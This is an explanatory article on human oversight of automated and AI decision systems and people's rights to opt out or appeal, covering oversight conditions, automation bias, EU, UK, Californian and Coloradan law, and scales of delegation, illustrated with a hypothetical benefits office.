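# Human oversight of AI systems and the right to opt out

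## What human oversight is and who can step in

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system while it works, judge what it produces, and override or stop it when it goes wrong. Employers, banks, hospitals and public authorities use AI systems to sort job applications, approve credit, read scans and assess benefit claims, and someone can lose a job or a month's rent because of a wrong output. Lawmakers often require oversight to reduce that risk, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The right to opt out addresses the same risk by letting people refuse an automated decision about them or reach a human instead.

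### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it.

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission to help companies choose among these arrangements, gives an everyday example of each. A doctor is in the loop when she asks an AI tool for possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition and then decides on the diagnosis and treatment herself. A driver is on the loop when a navigation system plans the route and she changes it on the way because of congestion. An online shop that automatically recommends products leaves humans out of the loop, but the stakes are low because the customer still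 decides whether to buy.

These labels describe a design, but people may behave quite differently from what the design assumes. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, so they were formally in the loop. But they frequently followed the rating, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS argues that when staff rely heavily on a recommendation, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone.

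In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A review takes 6 minutes, and a reviewer has 130 working hours a month, enough for 1,300 claims. To put a human in the loop for every claim, the office needs 1,000 hours of review a month, or nearly eight full-time reviewers. If it employs only one reviewer to check claims at random, she will see about 26 of the 200 wrong decisions, and the other 174 will go out unreviewed.

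### The overseer and the affected person

Two different kinds of people can step in. One is the overseer, whom the deployer assigns to monitor the system and intervene. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, as opposed to the provider, which built it. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the overseer may be an employee who works with the system every day or an outsider (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science). A patient who talks to a mental health chatbot at home is not an overseer, even though she may be the only human present.

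The affected person is the one the system decides about, or the one who bears the effects. She can opt out, which means refusing the automated decision before the system makes it. She can also ask for a human appeal, in which someone with the power to change the decision reviews it afterwards. Many people have encountered human appeals on social media, where software removes a post and a staff member reviews it after a complaint. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, it remains unclear whether the human's presence makes this process accountable or is largely symbolic.

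The overseer handles many cases and knows little about each, but may have the authority to halt the system for everyone. The affected person knows things about her own case that no file contains, such as that the job on her tax record ended in March, but she cannot see whether the same mistake has affected a thousand others. She also has to know that a system made the decision, and EDPS notes that people are not always aware of this. Appeals are therefore a poor substitute for oversight. Claimants at the benefits office have every reason to complain about a wrongful refusal, but no reason to complain about an overpayment until the office asks for the money back.

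### Monitoring, intervention and less harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the working definition from the Dagstuhl seminar, which describes oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to give named people the role and train them for it, so a clerk who happens to notice something odd doesn't count as oversight. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

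That last clause is demanding. If the benefits office hired eight reviewers and logged every approval but still wrongly refused as many claimants as before, its oversight would be ineffective.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, where a person takes the task back when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. She must know enough about the situation to take over safely. The second is error detection, where the system keeps working and the overseer has to recognise inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The third is what they call synergy, where human and system together do better than either would alone. This requires the overseer to also leave the system's correct outputs as they are.

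This is much harder at the benefits office. Suppose its reviewers read all 10,000 claims and correct 100 of the 200 wrong decisions, but also overturn 1% of the 9,800 right ones. They remove 100 errors and add 98, so 1,000 hours of review reduce the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 198.

Much of human oversight happens outside individual cases. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight, with examples from hospitals. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer follows the system over many patients, notices its accuracy drifting and retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining on the basis of patient reports where the rules or a contract require it. People in one layer can alert those in another, and the same person may hold several roles, as when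 a radiologist both uses a tool and oversees it. Some faults are visible only across many cases. If a benefits system refuses self-employed claimants twice as often as it should, a reviewer is unlikely to discover this by reading one refusal at a time, but someone might by looking at a month of refusals.

Dividing oversight among several people creates a risk that no one will be clearly responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

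### Four conditions for effective oversight

An organisation can measure harm only once the system is running, but it can check beforehand whether an overseer meets the conditions for preventing it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) count an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions, all of which she needs to reliably avert a risk. She must know about the risk and what would avert it (epistemic access), have such an action open to her (causal power), be able to carry it out (self-control) and want to do so (fitting intentions). Real failures usually involve more than one missing condition, but the lack of each produces a recognisable kind of bad oversight.

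An overseer who lacks only access to the relevant facts can reverse a decision but has no basis for judging whether to do so. For example, a conscientious benefits reviewer might see a claim number and the word "refuse", but not the payslips or the rule that the system applied. A similar problem arose in the Basque Country, where courts use a scale that predicts severe violence by an intimate partner. According to EDPS, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and in some instances followed them without critical evaluation. Sterz and colleagues require only that overseers know enough to do the job.

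If power to change the outcome is the missing piece, the overseer watches the harm happen. The plainest example that Sterz and colleagues give is a stop button that does not work. An organisation can produce the same effect with paperwork. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to EDPS the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. Poland's job centres came nearer to having real overseers. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm there sorted jobseekers into three categories of support and advisers could formally override it, yet some local managers discouraged or forbade them to do so. (The advisers also had too many cases and too little training, so access to the facts was failing as well.)

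Self-control means that a person can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who are drunk or badly short of sleep, as well as someone who watches over a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was overseeing the car. If the job itself can take away a person's self-control, as Sterz and colleagues suggest, replacing the driver would not have solved much.

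An overseer lacks fitting intentions when they could prevent the harm but do not try. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Performance targets are a more ordinary cause. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but management rewarded volume and many employees processed them without proper review. Well-meant rules can also discourage overseers from stepping in. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

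Access, power and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An office that denies its reviewers the facts or power they need therefore cannot fairly blame them afterwards, though Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers do end up as scapegoats. People seem to sense when these conditions are missing. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These results concern how overseers feel and don't show how many crashes they prevent.

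Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the conditions vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and they leave open how effective oversight must be.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Two of the four conditions, access and self-control, tend to weaken as a system improves. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), argued this about chemical plants and flight decks. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Those are the hardest moments and require more skill than average.

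However, skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, the same operator may perform like an inexperienced one, who overshoots and sets the process swinging around the target. Knowledge also fades, because people build it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

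Bainbridge also doubted that people could simply watch more closely. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer has the job because human judgment was not good enough, Bainbridge called checking it "an impossible task" for a human, since it is unclear what standard the human should use.

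She suggested remedies such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

Only some of this applies to office work. A benefits claim can wait a few hours, and reading files is more active than watching a dial. The impossible task also looks less impossible when reviewers have an independent standard to check against, and for a claim they have payslips and a statute. But the loss of practice carries over fully. If the system takes all the routine claims, new reviewers never see the ordinary cases that taught their predecessors to recognise a strange one. In a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge that borrowed her title, *Ironies of Automation*, the retired accident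 investigator Strauch judged that the problems she had raised were still unresolved after more than three decades of research.

According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that often needs human correction is not fit for use, so a deployer cannot rely on frequent errors to keep its overseers busy. Overseers should therefore mostly be watching systems that are nearly always right, the setting in which Bainbridge expected them to do badly.

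### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) stress in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. This bias leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice from the system.

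Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from the research that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The EDPS checklist, however, includes training against automation bias among its safeguards. The two are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it, and Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later. But a warning in an induction course is probably a very weak safeguard on its own.

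The bias is difficult to deal with partly because it grows out of sensible behaviour. As Sterz and colleagues observe, it is rational to focus on other things when a system works reliably, and people become careless after a long run without bad consequences. A reviewer in the benefits office sees 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so at six minutes a claim she encounters one error in about five hours of reading. If she approved everything unread, she would still be right 98% of the time, and months might pass before an appeal revealed a mistake.

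## Finding out what the law requires

EU lawmakers anticipated that human reviewers might approve everything without reading it. The AI Act mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

A deployer has to check for two kinds of duty. The AI Act requires deployers to have the system overseen. Data protection and consumer laws require them to let affected people refuse an automated decision or have a person review it. (The 2022 US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights proposed a similar right but never had legal force.) The same system can fall under both duties, and meeting one does not satisfy the other.

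### When the EU AI Act applies

The oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, which the European Commission expected to make up 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and decisions on public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device or a machine, that is regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

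None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation called the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, an annotated copy of the law.

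Public authorities have longer to comply for systems that are already in service when the duties start, unless the design changes significantly. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2030 as the deadline for these systems. A benefits office that buys a new system in 2028 must therefore comply at once, while an office with an older system may have two more years.

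### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. It has five paragraphs in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If a provider sells a system for sorting benefit claims into piles but can foresee that busy staff will treat one pile as refusals, it has to plan for that.

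Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that shows the payslip next to the recommendation. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of every refusal, or combine the two.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

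- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A benefits reviewer should know, for example, that the system handles irregular income badly.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A risk score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of fraud, or only that the claim looks riskier than 80% of other claims.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
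- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm.

The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows, and the last two concern what she can do. They correspond fairly well to the conditions of epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues set out. But the list does not mention time. A reviewer with 30 seconds per claim could be unable to use even excellent training and a working override button.

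The first four paragraphs also do not require a human in the loop. An overseer who watches decisions go out and can reverse them may be enough if that suits the risk.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, the guards cannot turn him away based on the match alone, or after only one colleague has confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who knows that the first has confirmed the match may simply agree.

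The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A mistaken match in these fields can get someone arrested or refused entry, so the exemption may remove the check where errors do the most harm.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources when they implement the provider's measures. The Act does not define "support", but the term is probably the best basis for arguing that a deployer must give its overseers enough time.

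Several other duties make oversight possible or give it consequences. Deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that it presents a risk as the Act defines it, even when staff use it as instructed;
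- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This assessment must describe the oversight measures and complaint mechanisms, according to *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary on the EDPS checklist by the law firm DLA Piper.

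Article 26 partly makes up for the exemption from the two-person check. When police use a high-risk system to identify someone from recorded footage, they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output. A targeted search for a suspect or convicted person also requires authorisation from a court or administrative authority within 48 hours, unless police are making the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts.

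Neither article gives the affected person a right to refuse the system or to appeal to a human. Article 86 of the Act lets her ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect her, but she must look to other laws if she wants someone to reconsider her case.

### Enforcing a duty of awareness

Suppose a regulator suspects that the benefits office's reviewers are not aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier explain why this would be hard to prove. Awareness is a mental state, so the regulator might instead try to show that the bias occurred. But one bad decision is rarely enough, because a reviewer who confirmed a wrongful refusal may have deferred to the system or simply misread a payslip. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many data points, and recreating the office's work afterwards would probably be too slow and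 expensive.

People also sometimes disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system considers its results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer might still judge it fair, since one more invitation would have closed the gap and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she accepts the output, it is hard to tell whether she was biased or exercising her judgment.

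Another problem is that the awareness clause binds the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer largely controls causes of automation bias such as workload, fatigue, training and accountability. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify. Providers could then comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, which the evidence on automation bias suggests would achieve very little.

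Their answer starts from the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. If oversight has to be effective, a provider cannot satisfy the law with a warning whose effect nobody has tested. They also argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that a deployer which controls the causes of the bias shares the duty to address it. For proof, they suggest that experts examine the conditions in which the overseers worked. Logs might show that a reviewer approved 400 claims in an afternoon at 20 seconds each. A psychologist could testify that nobody can assess a claim in that time, and the regulator would not need to know what the reviewer was thinking.

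This seems right for the flagrant cases, but it does not help much with a reviewer who spends six minutes on each claim and then defers to the system. Testing each oversight arrangement for bias would help. Laux and Ruschemeier mention this as a possible gold standard, but they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost. They propose instead that the technical standards now being prepared refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. No court has tested any of this, because the duties do not start until December 2027.

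Enforcement could also make overseers too distrustful of the system. A provider that fears a fine may design the system to cast doubt on its own outputs, which would lead overseers to overturn correct decisions. As the benefits office's figures showed, these reversals can add almost as many errors as review removes. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that they can also harm people's rights.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

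The EU's rules on refusing an automated decision predate the AI Act and are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers a refused benefit claim but not a poor film recommendation. The system does not have to be AI. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* gives credit scores, recruitment filters and insurance systems as everyday examples.

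Although the text speaks of a right, Article 22 works as a ban with exceptions, and nobody has to object before it applies. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only in these cases:

- The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person explicitly consents.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. She loses the ban's guarantee that a human will make the original decision, but she can appeal to a human afterwards.

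Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If one clerk's click were enough to take a decision outside it, the article would protect hardly anyone. The EU Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score that predicts whether a person will repay, and a bank then decides on the loan. SCHUFA could therefore argue that it made no decision itself. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

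The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency would have made no "decision" and the bank, which made one, could not have explained how the score was calculated.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the test is whether the automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. For example, Article 22 might still apply if the benefits office trained its reviewers, gave them authority and warned them about automation bias, but they routinely followed the system's refusals.

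### The Uber drivers and symbolic review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human reviewers had played a real part in Uber's decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts. Uber's systems had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court disagreed in the cases of three of the four drivers. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. The reviewers' involvement was little more than symbolic because nobody had heard the drivers' side and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

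The court looked for knowledge and power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. It expected Uber to produce the evidence, which is important because a driver cannot see what happens inside the company's office. In related cases against Uber and its competitor Ola, the same court ordered the companies to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems. People who suspect that a review is symbolic may need this kind of information before they can challenge it.

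### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. (The AI Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's duties, was a separate proposal.) The change would make the contract exception easier to use. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a company's claim that automation was necessary. Under the proposal, such an alternative would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim.

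In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to the Uber case. According to the netzpolitik.org article, they concluded that it would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts even if a human could have made the decision instead. Uber would have had less need to rely on its human reviewers, though the change would not have made their review any more meaningful.

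The proposal is not law, and the change may not survive. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 in an early compromise draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

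Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* both summarize that position. They list several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22, which suggests but doesn't prove that the Council left the article alone. Negotiations begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, and deployers have to follow the existing text until a new law applies.

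### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its rules on automated decisions. The Act replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. These removed the general ban, so an organisation may now fully automate a significant decision without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as it provides safeguards. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

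The tighter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion. An organisation that uses such data to make a fully automated significant decision needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis. A British benefits office could automate a decision about housing costs fairly freely, but it would face stricter limits on a disability claim that relies on medical records.

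The new law also defines "solely", the word that caused so much trouble in the EU. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics. The law does not fully define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

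For most people in the UK, the protection therefore now comes after the decision instead of before it. A right to contest decisions does little for a claimant who never challenges a wrong refusal.

### California

California's rules on automated decisions come closest to a true opt-out. The state's privacy agency adopted them in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare, and decisions on pay. The act applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it would not cover a public benefits office.

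The rules apply when a technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet all three parts of a test:

1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
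3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A loan officer who understands the score and has the authority to overrule it, but never opens the applicant's file, fails the second part. This part is more demanding than a test of her authority, because the business has to show that she reviewed the file.

If the rules apply, the business must tell people before it uses the technology on them. It must also let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a person instead. That person must understand the output, consider what the applicant submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer to offer appeals, since only people who are unhappy with a decision have a reason to appeal, whereas anyone could opt out.

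Two other exceptions cover work and education. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess someone's ability to do a job or a course when deciding whether to hire or admit them, or only to allocate work or set pay. In both cases the technology must work as intended and must not unlawfully discriminate. Neither exception requires the business to offer a human appeal, so a rejected job applicant in California may be unable to refuse the automated assessment or have a person review it.

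### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new act, SB 26-189, in May 2026, and its duties for developers and deployers start on 1 January 2027. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act covers decisions on education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services, including public benefits.

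People have no general right to refuse a covered system in advance, but deployers must give them clear notice when they interact with one. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can ask to see the personal data the system used, correct factual errors in it, and request meaningful human review and reconsideration. It makes sense to correct the data before the review, because a reviewer given the same wrong income figure will probably reach the same wrong result.

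The act covers technology whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, if it materially influences the outcome. A system can therefore be covered even if a human makes the final decision, though a deployer could argue that its staff decide for themselves and that the system has no material influence.

Enforcement is fairly lenient. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he considers a fix possible. The act gives individuals no new right to sue. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what deployers must disclose after an adverse decision.

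### The reward for adding a nominal reviewer

In the EU, the UK and California, the rules on refusal and appeal apply only when no human is sufficiently involved, so a deployer can avoid them by adding a reviewer. If the reviewer examines each case properly, the affected person benefits from human judgment without having to ask for it. But a nominal review costs far less. If the benefits office cut its reviews from six minutes a claim to 30 seconds, the monthly workload would fall from 1,000 hours to about 83, which is less than one full-time job.

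A claimant can be worse off with a nominal reviewer than with none. If the office admits that its decisions are fully automated, she can demand that a person intervene. If it lists a reviewer who clicked "approve", it may tell her that a human has already decided and that the rights attached to fully automated decisions do not apply. She must then show that the reviewer did not really consider her case, or persuade a regulator or court to make the office prove that the reviewer did.

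How often reviewers agree with the system does not show whether they are really checking the claims. Since the system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it on 98% of claims, and one who approves everything would agree on 100%. DLA Piper similarly notes that having almost no overrides may mean either that the system is excellent or that reviewers rely on it too much. A regulator would learn more from the time reviewers spend on each claim, the documents they open and the reasons they give for overrides, though a determined deployer could fake some of these too.

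Human review can become nominal without anyone acting in bad faith. DLA Piper describes how a recommendation can gradually become the default when reviewers have to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. Reviewers with enough cases to get through will choose the easier option and agree. The office might still believe that its staff decide every claim, and its written policy would support that belief.

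The AI Act has a similar weakness at an earlier stage. Adding an overseer does not generally take a high-risk system outside the Act, but Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. One exemption covers certain systems that check completed human assessments for unusual patterns and are not meant to replace or influence those assessments without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead people to defer even to a system meant only to support them. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and no authority checks this beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to address automation bias in that self-assessment. The exemption is not available for Annex III systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk.

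The SCHUFA and Uber rulings, the British definition and California's test all make nominal review riskier for a deployer, because under each of them a reviewer's job title is not enough. But they have an effect only if someone challenges the arrangement. A cautious deployer would do better to offer a human appeal even if it believes that its reviewers exempt it from the rules. An appeal protects people whose cases the deployer may have got wrong, and limits the damage if a court later finds that the reviewers were only symbolic.

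The table compares what an affected person can demand under each regime.

| Regime | Refusal beforehand, review afterwards or neither | What triggers it | What counts as real human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Neither; the duty is to have the system overseen | A high-risk system under Annex III or Annex I | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support, who can understand, override and stop the system |
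| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | A ban on fully automated decisions; review afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person with the information and authority to change the outcome, who does not simply draw on the automated result |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (in force) | Review afterwards; tighter limits beforehand for sensitive data | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | "Meaningful" involvement, taking account of how far the decision rests on profiling |
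| California's privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | Refusal beforehand, unless the business offers a human appeal; neither under some exceptions for work and education | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | A person who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Review afterwards | An adverse decision that the system materially influenced, even if a human took it | "Meaningful" human review and reconsideration on request |

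## Deciding how much to delegate to the system

Within these legal limits, a deployer must still choose a delegation level, which is how much of a task the system may do without asking a person. "The AI helps with claims" does not specify whether the system only fetches payslips or also refuses claims, or whether a reviewer can stop a refusal before the letter goes out. Engineers have written scales to answer such questions since the 1970s.

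### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on remote-controlled vehicles for underwater search and recovery. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguished ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and applies it to a refusal at the benefits office.

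| Level | What the system does | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A caseworker reads the claim and decides it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every outcome that the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a partial award and a refusal |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The screen recommends a refusal |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if a person approves | The letter goes out once a reviewer clicks "approve" |
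| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes the action in time | The letter goes out after 24 hours unless a reviewer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The letter goes out and appears on a reviewer's daily list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | The letter goes out and a reviewer can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | The letter goes out and the system reports only refusals that it rates as unusual |
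| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to people | The letter goes out and no reviewer hears of it |

An office that reviews every claim before the decision takes effect is at level 5, with a human in the loop. At levels 6 and 7 the human is on the loop. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when nobody acts. If all the reviewers are off sick for a week, about 2,300 claims wait at level 5, whereas at level 6 the decisions on them take effect without review.

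### A separate level for each function

One number for the whole job hides a lot. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the job into four functions, and a designer can set the level for each one separately. *What to Automate* (2013) calls the function the "type" of automation and the division of control between human and machine its "level". At the benefits office, the four settings might be:

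- **Gathering information:** high. The system fetches payslips and tax records for every claim without asking.
- **Analysing it:** fairly high. The system calculates average income and flags records that disagree, but a reviewer can open the documents and redo the sum.
- **Deciding:** moderate. The system recommends one outcome.
- **Acting:** low. The system sends the letter only after a reviewer approves it.

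On the older scale, this office is at level 5, and so is an office where a caseworker types in every income figure herself and the system only applies the rule. The two would fail differently, because in this office a payslip from the wrong person can enter the calculation before anyone has looked at the file. The recommendation will then follow correctly from a wrong number, so a reviewer who checks only the reasoning will miss the error.

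### Driving levels and user roles

The most widely used scale today is for cars, from the engineering association SAE International, which defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2, the driver must watch the road at all times, even if the car steers and brakes by itself. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. (The section on handing back control discusses how long this takes.) At level 4, the driver never has to take over within the car's specified conditions, such as certain streets in good weather. At level 5, the car can drive anywhere a person could.

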